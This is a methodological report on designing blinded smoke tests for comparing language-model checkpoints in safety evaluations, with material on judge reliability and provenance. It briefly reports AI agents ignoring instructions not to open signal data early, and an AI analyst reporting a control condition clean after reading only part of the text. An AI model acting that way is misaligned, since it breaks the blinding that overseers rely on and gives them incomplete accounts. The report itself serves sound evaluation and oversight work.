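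Some evidence suggests that physicists were biased. Roodman cites measurements of the ratio of two B meson lifetimes that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recounts how Luis Alvarez proposed a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. He had noticed that the group's result depended on several corrections and on decisions about which runs to accept. The group published no further results on free quarks.

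Golub is not persuaded by the case for blinding. A 2005 review by Klein and Roodman, which supports blinding, plots historical measurements that cluster around earlier published averages and then shift. Golub points out that the large shifts coincide with large gains in accuracy, which suggests that new techniques caused the shifts, and that Klein and Roodman say they cannot show conclusively that bias occurred. He also argues that blinding hides clues to systematic errors. KTeV, for example, had to reveal the secret sign early to study such errors fully. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, adds that physicists apply blinding inconsistently and that its traditional form doesn't suit many searches.

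Golub's concern about hidden errors applies to a smoke test too. If the judge labels every response safe, a count of usable labels will look perfect. The team needs another way to catch this, such as test items with known answers. But a smoke test hides much less than a blind analysis in physics does, and for a shorter time. The pilot can examine the labels under a registered plan, so the team has another chance to catch an error it missed before the main study begins.

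*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents carry out whole analyses of archived collider data but see the real data in stages. The agents first work with simulated data, then analyse a random 10% of the real data from the signal region. The system then stops and presents a summary to a human, who can approve the full analysis, request changes or end the project. This lets the human object to the method before anyone knows the full result.

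The blinding has two weaknesses. The agents are told not to open the signal data early, but Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. The last step also uses the complete dataset, including the 10% sample, so if the human requests changes after seeing that sample, the result is no longer fully blind by the standard described above.

One of their analyses also shows how hard it is to judge a repair made after unblinding. The agent measured how often the Higgs boson decays to a pair of particles called taus, on a scale where 1 is the theoretical prediction. The first unblinded fit gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then found that it had assigned an arbitrary uncertainty to an important background, although it had already measured that background directly. Including the measurement changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The repair improved the analysis,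 but the first result was already compatible with the prediction. It is hard to know whether the agent would have found the fault if the first fit had given 1.20.

### Interim results in clinical trials

Medicine restricts access to results while a trial is still running. The FDA draft recommends that participants, investigators and the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) not see individual treatment assignments or accumulating results by treatment group. If the design requires someone to review this information, an independent committee outside the sponsor does it. Access is restricted because knowing interim results can change people's behaviour in ways that are difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for. For example, investigators who see a disappointing early estimate may recruit fewer patients.

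Part of this reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because a checkpoint won't answer differently if somebody has seen its score. A development team's position is closer to the sponsor's, since the team can benefit from one result and also have the power to change the study.

The draft advises against showing results by group, even under neutral labels such as A and B. The same applies to checkpoints, because a team that sees a higher unsafe rate for A can still look for errors that favour B, and it may recognise the checkpoints from the length or style of their responses.

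Decisions based on hidden results can also reveal them. If a trial's new sample size depends on the interim effect, anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work out the effect. Similarly, if a smoke-test gate stops the study when RL is more than 10 points worse, the team would learn something about safety whether or not the study stopped. A gate based on coverage, errors and provenance avoids this. The draft treats the medical counterparts of coverage, such as enrolment, data quality and withdrawals, as matters for routine monitoring.

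### Partial blinding

A team can sometimes learn what it needs to design an evaluation without learning which checkpoint is safer. Xiao (2026), in *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, gives an example from computer-aided design. Xiao trained a small language model to complete programs that describe solid parts, given a header that names features such as a circular profile, and tested what happens when the header is wrong. Before calculating any effect, Xiao ran a script that counted the programs on which two conditions got different scores. The script had no code for averages, signs or significance tests. There were between 113 and 126 such programs for each training seed, above the minimum of 60, so the study went ahead at its planned size.

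In a comparison of checkpoints, this means revealing the number of discordant pairs, $b+c$, and hiding $b-c$, which gives the direction of the difference. The protection is weaker in a tiny run. If 20 prompts produce one discordant pair, the team knows that the rates differ by 5 percentage points, but not which checkpoint has the higher rate.

Another part of Xiao's study was blind on one side only. Xiao also trained a control model on mismatched headers, so that it couldn't learn what the headers meant. The test asked whether a wrong header lowered the standard model's score more than the control's:

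$$D = \text{drop}_{\text{standard}} - \text{drop}_{\text{control}}.$$

When Xiao froze the plan for this test on 400 programs, the standard model's results on those programs were already known, but the control had not yet run on them. Xiao calls the blinding asymmetric and argues that the test was still prospective, because nobody could calculate $D$ without the control's results.

That is correct, but the outcome was easier to predict than in a fully blind test. The standard model's drop was substantial, so $D$ would be positive unless the control dropped about as much. Xiao also had some basis for guessing the control's result, because the same control checkpoints had gone through an earlier, smaller evaluation. But Xiao kept the decision rules and thresholds from that evaluation's protocol unchanged, which left little room to adjust the test to the standard model's known results.

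Teams that study released checkpoints will often know some of the results already. Anyone comparing SFT and RL in OLMo 3, for example, can look up the rates that Latif and colleagues published, and a team that has seen them will still know them when the smoke test's labels are hidden. Registering the test before the model exists avoids this problem. A team with existing checkpoints should list the results it already knows in its preregistration and run the known checkpoint again on the new prompts. Two rates have been published for Instruct after SFT, and reusing only the lower one would add almost a point to the apparent rise at RL.

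## Running the blinded smoke test

The hypothetical team has four checkpoints, so a smoke test with 20 prompts produces 80 responses and 80 safety labels. Nobody on the team reads them. The run has six steps:

1. Take the prompts from a pool that neither the pilot nor the main study will use.
2. Send every prompt to every checkpoint, with the settings planned for the main study.
3. Pass every response to the judge.
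4. Seal the responses and labels. A script encrypts them, and somebody outside the team keeps the key.
5. Print a report on coverage and provenance and apply the gate to it.
6. Leave the data out of all later analyses, whether or not the run passed.

No published study appears to have followed this whole procedure when comparing checkpoints for safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tracks risky behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as the number of training examples grows, and uses guards to decide whether a checkpoint counts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) registered each prediction, its metric and the rule for interpreting the result before the relevant run. Both are closer to a pilot or a confirmatory study than to a blinded smoke test. Most steps of the procedure have precedents elsewhere.

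### Prompts that no later stage will use

A first run on a test set can make it unsuitable for confirmatory testing. In one part of their study, Latif and colleagues trained reasoning models to be safer and tested them on 200 prompts that they had already used to evaluate earlier runs. Their archive also contains smoke tests and aborted runs. The prompts do not overlap with the training data, but Latif and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts are not an untouched confirmatory set.

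Discarding the smoke-test responses isn't enough if the same prompts are used again later. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of the abilities that models lose in preference training, the team found a fault in its scoring rule, froze a corrected rule before the confirmatory run, and discarded the measurement made with the old one. But two of the eight training seeds in the confirmatory run exactly repeated pilot seeds, one of them only up to an intermediate point. Repeating a run exactly gives no new information. A checkpoint with greedy decoding often gives the same response to the same prompt, so the evaluation team should retire the smoke-test prompts too.

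Harmful requests are scarcer than synthetic tasks, which a program can generate in any number. If the main study uses SORRY-Bench, taking 20 of its 440 requests for the smoke test would leave some categories with fewer prompts than others. The team could use prompts from AILuminate instead, after checking that none is a near copy of a SORRY-Bench request.

A random sample will probably miss rare technical problems. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of attempts to correct language models by changing their internal activity, could not run six of its 3,652 items because they were so long that they needed more than 24 GB of memory. A random sample of 20 items would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the six. The team can test for this problem by running a harmless text padded to the length of the longest prompt it plans to use.

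### The coverage and provenance report

A cell is one prompt run on one checkpoint. Coverage has to be measured against the number of cells in the plan. If a script counts the rows in the output file instead, it misses any cell that crashed before writing a row, and coverage looks complete when it isn't.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether the lessons AI agents write after a task carry chance outcomes into later decisions. The design implies 90,112 answers from the models that read the lessons. The study reports 90,106 requests and 90,084 answers, so 99.97% of the implied answers were obtained. Dividing by requests instead would have given nearly the same figure but left out the six cells that had no request.

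The report should also explain why any items were not run. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* lists the six items that could not be run, gives the cause, and states that three came from the training data, three from the development data and none from the sealed evaluation set. Readers can then see that the exclusions did not affect the final result.

A response is truncated when it reaches the token limit. How much truncation matters depends on the judge. When Lu and colleagues checked their refusal detector, they generated at most 256 new tokens per response. That is usually enough to detect a refusal but may be too short for a judge that looks for substantive help.

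The provenance fields help the team find faults that don't reduce coverage. If two checkpoints have the same weights hash, the pipeline has loaded one model twice, and the study would probably conclude that training changed nothing. The tokenizer and chat template also need hashes because they affect what the model receives. The report also includes the exact code revision and whether there were uncommitted changes. Bronder (2026) stored both in every log for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*. The log of one run shows uncommitted changes at launch, and Bronder can only say that they most plausibly concerned an analysis script.

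The settings of the serving software that runs the model include numerical precision. Latif and colleagues ran their 0.6B and 1.7B checkpoints with 16-bit numbers but compressed the weights of the 4B and 8B checkpoints to 4 bits. Precision can change a result. One prediction in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* was that the models would score higher on one measure for a style task than for a tool-use task at every checkpoint. The prediction held at none of four checkpoints with 16-bit numbers and at two of four with a 4-bit format.

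Outsiders can't hash the weights of a model behind an API. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, asks for the access date, the model identifier, the decoding settings and a description of the safety systems around the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which safeguards each tested version had. This matters when comparing checkpoints, because a content filter around only one of them could produce the whole difference in their results.

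Here is a report for the hypothetical team, with shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Second attempt; in the first, the parser could not read the judge's output |
| Planned cells | 80 (20 prompts on 4 checkpoints) |
| Completed responses | 80 |
| Errors and empty responses | 0 |
| Truncation | Pass (limit: 2 of 20 at any checkpoint) |
| Judge outputs the parser could not read | 0 |
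| Missing labels | 0 |
| Control prompts with the expected answer | 8 of 8 |
| Planted answers with the expected label | 12 of 12 |
| Weights | Base 7c1e, SFT 03fa, DPO b92d, RL e640; all as planned |
| Tokenizer | 51d8 for all four |
| Chat template | None for Base; a77c for SFT, DPO and RL |
| Prompts | 2e09; no overlap with later pools |
| Code | Revision 4f3b, no unsaved changes |
| Judge | Version 2.1, instructions c815 |
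| Decoding | Temperature 0.6, seed 11, limit 4,096 tokens |
| Serving software | Version 3.2, 16-bit numbers, same type of GPU for all four |
| Safeguards | No content filter around any checkpoint |
| Gate | Pass |

The control prompts and planted answers are extra items, outside the 80 cells, that test whether the checkpoints and the judge work at all.

### What 80 responses without a failure can show

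If $n$ independent responses contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The upper bound is the failure rate at which a run would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. It is 3.7% for all 80 responses and 13.9% for the 20 responses from a single checkpoint. The 3.7% figure applies only if faults are equally likely at every checkpoint. Even then, it is too low when failures depend on the prompt, because the 80 responses come from only 20 prompts.

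If a fault affects a share $q$ of one checkpoint's responses, the probability that it appears at least once in 20 responses is $1-(1-q)^{20}$. This is 88% for a fault that affects 10% of responses, 64% for one that affects 5%, and 33% for one that affects 2%. A smoke test is therefore good at catching a missing template marker, which would affect almost every response, and poor at catching rare faults.

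Rare faults can still matter. If 10% of the RL checkpoint's responses went missing in the main study, its unsafe rate could vary by 10 percentage points depending on what they contained, which is more than the team's 4-point margin. The team would need 74 responses from one checkpoint without a failure to bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 4%. The team therefore has to keep monitoring coverage in the pilot and the main study.

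### The gate

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ied how AI agents lose or alter a user's requirements when they pass a task to one another, and compared several forms of handoff. Before the main run, the team checked the setup on practice tasks. The check allowed format failures in at most 10% of final answers overall and at most 25% for any one form of handoff. At most 10% of verdicts from the model that checked decisions could be unreadable. If the setup failed, the study had to stop until the team had registered a new version.

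The 25% limit would be too generous for comparing checkpoints. With 20 responses per checkpoint, it allows five failures, so a fault that affects 30% of one checkpoint's responses would pass about 42% of the time. Chen and colleagues can tolerate more failures because they count an unreadable final answer as a failed task. The hypothetical team is measuring an unsafe rate, and it isn't obvious how to count a missing response.

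Stricter pass criteria suit a small run. The run passes only if every planned response and label exists, truncation stays within its limit, all hashes match the plan, and all planted and control items come out as expected. If anything fails, the team finds the cause, fixes it for every checkpoint it could affect, and reruns the test. The team can reuse the prompts because nobody has seen the outcomes.

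The team shouldn't rerun the test without a repair. A single run misses a fault that affects 5% of one checkpoint's responses about 36% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three runs misses it is about 74%. The report should therefore list every attempt and what changed between them.

### How coverage reveals the outcomes

Refusals are usually short, and detailed help with a harmful request is usually long. A count of truncated responses for each checkpoint can therefore show which one is less safe, even if every label stays hidden.

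Suppose that 80% of unsafe responses reach the token limit but only 2% of safe ones do. A checkpoint with an unsafe rate of 5% would then have about 6% of its responses truncated, and one with an unsafe rate of 25% would have about 21%. In a sample of 20 responses, the first would have about one truncation and the second about four. A team that knows how its models refuse could make a good guess at the difference in unsafe rates from these counts. Guessing is harder with reasoning models, whose traces may be long even when they refuse.

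Reporting "pass" or "fail" for each checkpoint instead of the counts can still reveal which one is safer. If at most two truncated responses are allowed, the safer checkpoint in this example would pass 89% of the time and the less safe one only 16%. A single verdict for the whole run is better, because a failure doesn't show which checkpoint caused it. If the run fails the truncation check, the team raises the response length limit for all checkpoints that share it. The team can also count each checkpoint's truncated responses to long but harmless requests, since these counts reveal little about the unsafe rate.

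Response length can also be inferred from data that people don't usually treat as results, such as running time, token bills and the size of an encrypted file. The team can pad the files to a fixed size and keep the usage figures away from anyone who can change the design. If the report lists a separate hash for every response, anyone can hash a stock refusal sentence and count the matches. Listing a single hash for the whole sealed archive avoids this.

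Missing labels can also be informative because a judge that is itself a safety-trained language model may decline to process harmful text, or its provider's filter may block the request. Labels would then go missing mostly for unsafe responses. The person with the key can check for this and tell the team only that the judge needs replacing or reconfiguring.

A blinded smoke test should have a fixed length, because a stopping rule based on outcomes can reveal those outcomes, as it can in clinical trials. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a training run ends early when two checkpoints in a row meet the target and its guards, so the number of completed checkpoints shows when the model met the target.

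The definition of coverage depends on the research question. Nakayashiki used operational measures, including the number of refusals, to decide which models to include. In that study, refusing to choose between two tools was a technical failure. In a study of harmful requests, refusals are close to the main outcome, so a gate based on them would select checkpoints by their safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to disclose how much refusals affected an evaluation, and the team can report this after the main study.

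### Bugs in text that nobody reads

Hiding the responses may also hide bugs in them. Bronder found an example in a text-adventure game in which one model played and another translated its messages into moves. The player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded this as a decision to stop and a claim to have completed the quest. In the final experiment, 256 games ended with a recorded decision to stop. Every decision had a confidence value, so the records looked complete, but in 11 of these games the player had not clearly decided to stop. Counting missing values would not have revealed this, but anyone who read those messages would probably have noticed.

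The team can find some of these faults with planted answers. For example, it can write six clearly unsafe answers and six clearly safe ones, including a refusal and a harmless text that mentions a dangerous subject, and send them through the judge in the same format as real responses. A judge that labels everything safe would get six of them wrong. Planted answers reveal only gross faults, though. Even if the judge labels all six unsafe answers correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe answers it misses is 39%.

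The checkpoints need their own test because the right file can still load badly. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) audited models for prefix invariance, meaning that later text should not change what a model computes for earlier text. The audit reported a model as clean if it found no violations, but some models had loaded in such a damaged state that it could not have found any. The team plants violations and accepts a clean verdict only if the audit detects them on the same loaded checkpoint. Without this rule, the team would have published three false clean verdicts.

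The hypothetical team gives each checkpoint two harmless control prompts for a similar purpose. One asks for a simple fact and the other for a short list, both written so that Base can continue them as plain text. The team may read these responses in full. If a checkpoint produces nonsense, its failure to answer harmful requests would not be evidence of safety. To confirm that one of their models still worked after DPO, Lu and colleagues ran more thorough checks of this kind, testing its instruction following and general ability.

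The team can also read responses to harmful requests if they come from a sacrificial checkpoint, which belongs to the same model family but has no role in the study. The team runs this checkpoint through the whole pipeline, reads everything, and corrects whatever looks wrong. It should avoid a checkpoint between SFT and RL on the training path, since this could hint at the result. An early SFT checkpoint would be safer. The team can find faults in the shared code, template and judge this way, but will miss anything that affects only one of the study's own checkpoints.

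Somebody outside the analysis can check the sealed responses for those faults. The reader gets them in random order without checkpoint names and looks for a fixed list of problems, such as stray template markers, endless repetition, text in the wrong language, or an answer to a different prompt. The list should contain only mechanical faults, because reports of doubtful labels would show the team what the responses contain.

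The reader should read all 80 responses. Before the final experiment, Bronder's lead analyst, an AI model, read only the first four of about twelve passages per condition in a smoke run and reported that the control condition was clean. A separate copy of the model read the complete text and found that the control narrator understated how much of the player's budget remained. The fault appeared mainly in the middle of the game, which the first copy had not read. Bronder notes that two copies of one model share the same assumptions, so a person or a different model would be a better check.

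### Who may break the blind

A response may reveal a danger that needs action before the study ends. It could contain a working password, private information about a real person, or a workable method for mass harm that isn't already easy to find. If the checkpoint can use tools, it may also have done something outside the test environment. None of the studies discussed here gives rules for these cases, so the rules in this report are based on reasoning.

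The plan should name one person who may open the sealed files, and a deputy. Neither should have any say in the design. The outside reader is a natural choice because they already see the responses. If the danger is real, the named person informs whoever can act on it, such as the developer's security staff, and can stop the run. Neither step requires the team's permission.

A high unsafe rate is not an emergency in this sense, because the team chose harmful requests expecting some unsafe responses, and 20 prompts can't show that one checkpoint is worse. The team should state this in the plan, or a worried reader may report the difference that the blinding is meant to hide. However, if a model already in public use gives even one dangerous response, the team should tell its developer immediately.

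The named person records when they opened the files, what they saw and whom they told. The design team learns that somebody broke the blind and whether the run can continue. Any member of the design team who has to help with the response should take no further part in choosing the prompts, the judge or the analysis. A very small team may be unable to do this, in which case the preregistration should state what the team knew. Losing the data matters little because the team was going to discard them.

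### Four first runs in practice

Nakayashiki, Bronder, Sharma (2026), and Chen and colleagues all describe a technical check before their main runs. Sharma's paper, *Spatial Atlas*, is about an AI system that answers questions about distances in images. None of them compares checkpoints for safety.

| Study | What ran | Treatment of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six practice tasks | No scoring against correct answers, no estimates of effects |
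| Nakayashiki | Two practice scenarios | Records locked after the run passed |
| Sharma | Four versions of the system, eight answers each | Correct answers sealed, no scores |
| Bronder | Five experimental conditions | Open to the analyst |

The check by Chen and colleagues is the closest to a blinded smoke test, although they call it a pilot. They also ran a separate smoke test, which they describe as "plumbing evidence only" and exclude. On the pilot's first attempt, 67% of the messages meant to pass on the user's requirements were unusable for two forms of handoff, and the parser could not read any of the checking model's verdicts. Qwen3-8B, the model under test, had wrapped valid output in an extra layer named after the format, apparently copying the worked example in its prompt. The team added a parsing rule and one sentence of instructions, the same for all forms of handoff, and the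 second attempt had no such failures.

The study treats an unreadable verdict as no objection from the checking model. Without the check, this fault would therefore have looked like a finding that the checking model approved every decision.

Chen and colleagues did not repeat the check when they added two more models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, produced no usable list of requirements in eight of 36 tasks (22%), above the original check's limit of 10%. By then the team had seen the results, and it did not change the parser. It acknowledges that some comparisons for this model partly reflect the format problem. A checkpoint study faces the same risk if it runs its smoke test on the SFT checkpoint and assumes that the RL checkpoint will behave the same way.

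Sharma is the most careful about what such a run can show. The four versions produced 32 answers without a retry. Sharma claims only "operational integrity" and lists what the run does not establish, including accuracy and statistical significance. The software rejects any record with a field that looks like a label, but it can check only what the run writes. The claim that the labels stayed sealed therefore depends on a private record that outsiders can't inspect.

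Sealing the labels protects that study more than it would protect a safety evaluation. The study's labels were correct answers that existed before the run, and a distance alone doesn't show whether it is right. People can recognise a harmful response without a label, so the hypothetical team seals the responses too. In the study's run, one version was supposed to receive the wrong image as a control, but the public code doesn't show whether its distance calculation used that image or the original. A recorded hash of each step's input would have shown which.

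Nakayashiki ran the smoke test after freezing the protocol. The launch program would not contact any model until it had verified the hashes, the timestamp and the public copy of the plan. A smoke test at this stage is a good final check that the frozen version works, but it came too late to keep outcomes from influencing the design. Five development runs had already shaped the study, and some changes were made after descriptive results had been read. Those changes may well have improved it, since one removed a condition that, according to an audit, measured the order of the tools in a list. A team that wants both protections can run a blinded smoke test early and repeat it after the freeze.

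Because the analyst and the auditor could read Bronder's smoke run, they corrected the program that detected false statements about the budget, and Bronder recorded the narrator's bias in the preregistration before the final experiment began. But the team also learned something about the behaviour it was about to measure, so the run was partly an exploratory pilot.

The paper also reports that Bronder drafted the rules for the first experiment while it was running, though before anyone had read a sample. For the second, Bronder saved the rules 18 seconds before launch, after a repeated smoke test had passed, and treated the decision to launch as approval. The formal approval came later, with a dated note. Only the third experiment had full approval in advance, after the audit and a smoke run of all five conditions.

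The logs of the second experiment contain the code revision, which is good evidence that the rules existed before the results. But the logs aren't evidence that anyone checked the smoke test results against a written gate before deciding to launch. The hypothetical team can provide that evidence by saving a signed and dated verdict with the report before starting the pilot.

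## Why full coverage and clean provenance do not show that the measurement is reliable

The hypothetical team's smoke report shows all 80 responses, no missing labels, and hashes that match the plan. The team still doesn't know whether the judge would give the same labels if it read the responses again. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, by Haoyuan Zhu and Jie Zhang, describes a project in which the decisive runs had perfect execution records but the measurements were too unstable to use.

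Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model can tell from a partly written solution whether the final answer will be right. One model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the observer, read the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps and estimated the probability that the answer would be correct. Before testing their hypothesis, they required the observer to pass several consistency checks. It never passed all of them, so the hypothesis remains untested.

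### Two clean runs and two failed gates

The main run of the first campaign sent 3,312 requests and measured a tenth of the items twice. The gate compared the order of the four solutions in the two measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order. The median correlation had to reach 0.90 but was 0.400, and 29 of the 31 usable groups fell below the threshold.

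In the second campaign, a judge model ranked ten candidate solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, the team resent 100 of these requests, byte-for-byte identical. The gate required 99% of the new rankings to match the originals exactly, but only 78% did.

| | Repeats within one run | Replays the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 3,312 of 3,312 | 100 of 100 |
| Retries, transport errors, refusals | 0 | 0 |
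| Usable output | 1,496 of 1,496 pairs | 100 of 100 |
| Model name returned by the provider | Constant | Constant |
| Required agreement | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Measured agreement | 0.400 | 0.78 |

A smoke-test gate based on coverage and provenance would have passed both runs. The two campaigns made 52,988 request attempts in total, including some faulty sessions that Zhu and Zhang list and exclude. That total is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because the two verdicts rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replays.

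### Why the readings disagreed

An early version of the observer answered with the letter A or B, one meaning "correct" and the other "incorrect". When Zhu and Zhang swapped the meanings of the letters, the order of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median rank correlation of −0.632. They measured the bias as

$$b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{2},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the log-odds that the observer gave to "correct" under the two assignments of letters. If the letters made no difference, $b$ would be zero apart from noise. Its median was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for incorrect ones. A constant preference for one letter would have shifted every solution equally and left the ranking intact, but this preference depended on the very thing the observer was supposed to measure.

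In the main run, the observer therefore answered every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, and the measurement was the average $(z_1+z_2)/2$. The observer was still biased, but averaging cancelled most of the bias. A safety judge that answers "A" for safe and "B" for unsafe could have the same problem, and a team can check for it by swapping the letters on stored responses.

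After this repair, the probabilities themselves repeated well, with a median change of 0.0067 against a permitted 0.03. The rankings still failed because solutions in the same group often had nearly identical probabilities. In the typical group, the two closest solutions differed by about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, roughly 20 million times less than the typical change on a repeat, and 12 of the 32 groups contained exact ties. The task design caused this, because about 78% of the solutions were correct and only 16% of the problems had both correct and incorrect solutions.

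More sampling would not have made the measurement reliable. Zhu and Zhang simulated a design with 500 samples per measurement, or 748,000 calls. The median rank correlation rose to only 0.57, and the design failed the gate in all 500 simulations. Averaging reduces noise, but it can't create a difference between two solutions that have the same score. A safety team comparing two almost equally safe checkpoints will have the same problem. The estimated difference may stay close to zero in every run while the order of the checkpoints changes from run to run.

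Another problem in the second campaign was that identical requests produced different rankings, even with greedy decoding. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by a swap of two neighbours. A provider's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the batch size can change how calculations are rounded. A tiny rounding difference sometimes changes one token, and the rest of the output may then change too. This explanation fits the results, but nobody outside the provider can confirm it.

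### One set of replays, three scores

The size of the disagreement depends on how one counts it:

| What has to agree | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking | 78 of 100, or 0.78 |
| The top candidate | 95 of 100, or 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of candidates | 4,436 of 4,500, or 0.986 |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and if the order of even one pair changes, the whole ranking counts as different. Zhu and Zhang had fixed the strictest measure in advance and prohibited substitutes. If they had been free to choose a measure afterwards, they could have described the same replays as nearly stable.

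They recommend a gate that matches the claim it supports. If a study uses only the top candidate, the gate should test whether the top candidate stays the same. The hypothetical team's claim is about a difference in unsafe rates, so label agreement alone is not enough. Suppose two rounds of labelling agree on 98% of 440 responses from each checkpoint, so that about nine labels per checkpoint change. If the changes go about equally in both directions, the rates hardly move. But if all nine of the RL checkpoint's labels change from safe to unsafe while the changes at SFT cancel out, the difference grows by about 2 percentage points, half the team's margin. The team should therefore also report how much the estimated difference changes between rounds.

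### Waiting, changing provider and self-hosting

Zhu and Zhang first called the changes between replays "overnight drift" because they assumed the provider had changed something. To test this, they sent the same 100 requests in five sessions a day on two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between sessions on the same day and 0.800 between sessions on different days. The original agreement of 0.78 was within the range for a single day, so the overnight wait had no detectable effect, and the changes were within the noise floor of that judge on that task.

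A second round over five days gave almost the same result, 0.815 and 0.810. But median agreement within a day ranged from 0.78 to 0.825. Nothing in the records identified the least stable day in advance, so a team can't plan to run its study on a stable day.

Changing the provider didn't help either. The same test on models from four providers gave median same-day agreement of 0.879 for DeepSeek, 0.850 for OpenAI, 0.775 for Qwen and 0.740 for Mistral. These figures measure how often each model repeated its own judgments, and a more consistent model may still be a worse judge.

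The last test used an open model as the judge, on a private server with software designed to make each result independent of the batch. When the server was otherwise idle, 98.7% of the well-formed rankings agreed. With eight other streams of requests running, agreement fell to 89.3%, and disagreement was 8.4 times as common. Load alone can therefore make rankings as unstable as those from commercial providers, but the test does not show that load is the cause there. It covered only one model on one type of hardware.

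### What a model's name identifies

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation should report how precisely it identifies the model it uses. They distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the record identifies | What the study can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | How that service behaved during the observation period |
| L1 | A snapshot fixed by the provider | The weights were fixed, but outputs may still vary |
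| L2 | A hash of self-hosted weights, with controlled software and hardware | Much better repeatability on a quiet server; exact repetition has to be tested |

L1 is easy to overrate because a fixed snapshot only rules out a change of weights. The software and hardware around the weights can still affect the output. Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the configuration behind a response. Qwen and Mistral returned none. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than responses with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint stayed the same, but 12% of the model's rankings changed.

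The levels apply separately to each model in a study. The hypothetical team's smoke report contains hashes of the checkpoints' weights but only a version number for the judge. If a commercial provider hosts the judge, the unsafe rates depend on a component that is at L1 at best, even though the checkpoints are close to L2.

### Pilot, simulate, freeze

Both decisive gates set a threshold for a quantity that nobody had measured. If the replays had been independent, a judge with DeepSeek's agreement of 0.879, the highest of the four, would have passed the 99% gate about once in 27,000 attempts. Even a judge whose true agreement was exactly 99% would have failed about a quarter of the time. Almost any judge of this kind would fail, so the gate could hardly distinguish a usable judge from an unusable one.

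Zhu and Zhang recommend a fixed procedure:

1. Run a pilot that measures the noise floor and the size of the differences the study has to detect.
2. Simulate how often a sound instrument and a faulty one would pass the proposed gate.
3. Freeze the threshold only if the sound instrument passes at least 90% of the time and the faulty one at most 10%.

For example, the hypothetical team could have its judge label 200 stored responses twice. Suppose it considers the judge sound if 1% of the labels change and faulty if 5% do. If the changes are independent, these are the chances of passing:

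| Changed labels allowed | Sound judge passes | Faulty judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 95% | 3% |
| 8 | more than 99% | 33% |

A limit of four changes meets both requirements. A limit of two, which is 1% of 200, would reject a sound judge about a third of the time, and a limit of eight would accept too many faulty ones. The binomial distribution is enough for this calculation, but a gate on a median or on correlated measurements usually needs a simulation.

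The team should define "faulty" by the size of error that would change the main study's conclusion, because the pilot's results can't show how accurate the judge needs to be. If the team waited until it had seen those results, it could always choose a definition that its judge passes.

If a single call does not give a stable enough reading, the study can define the measurement as a combination of several calls. In a simulation by Zhu and Zhang, two combined rankings agreed exactly 94% of the time when each was based on three calls, and 99.9% when each was based on nine. A safety study could use the majority label from five calls. The team must fix the number of calls and the method of combining them in advance, because otherwise it could keep making calls until it got the result it wanted.

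The procedure uses few resources compared with a failed study. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, 2% of the number they made, would have shown that neither threshold could be met.

### How much of this applies to safety labels

A ranking of ten similar solutions is unusually fragile. A safe or unsafe label should change less often, because a small disturbance can flip it only when the response is close to the judge's threshold. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from one observer model and one kind of arithmetic task, which Zhu and Zhang acknowledge made the instability worse. The figures of 0.400 and 0.78 are therefore poor estimates for a safety judge.

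Safety judges were more consistent when tested directly. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that read images, had its judge score the same outputs three times, and the scores varied little compared with the gaps between models. Latif and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 label the stored outputs of four VibeThinker-3B versions five times, and all five labels agreed in 98.67% of cases. In a separate check of three judges, repeated labels agreed 95–99% of the time.

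But the comparison was not repeatable, even though the judge was. The estimated difference from the original model changed by 8.5 percentage points between the two VibeThinker runs described earlier. Repeated labelling of the second run's outputs changed the difference by only 1 point, from −5.5 to −4.5. Most of the change between runs must have come from the responses, since at most one in 100 was identical in the two runs. Typical pairs shared their first few hundred characters and then diverged, as one would expect if a rounding difference had changed a token.

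A checkpoint study has at least two sources of noise to measure. Relabelling the same responses shows how much the judge's labels vary, and generating new responses from the same checkpoint shows how much the checkpoint's output varies. A team that only relabels could greatly underestimate its noise floor.

Repeatable verdicts under one set of instructions also don't show that a judge would give the same verdicts under another wording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether the actions of AI agents complied with a written policy. They ran each request three times to measure the ordinary variation, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. For one judge, a rewording changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond that ordinary variation. A larger model showed no such excess, so the problem isn't universal, but it is still a reason to freeze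 the judge's instructions word for word.

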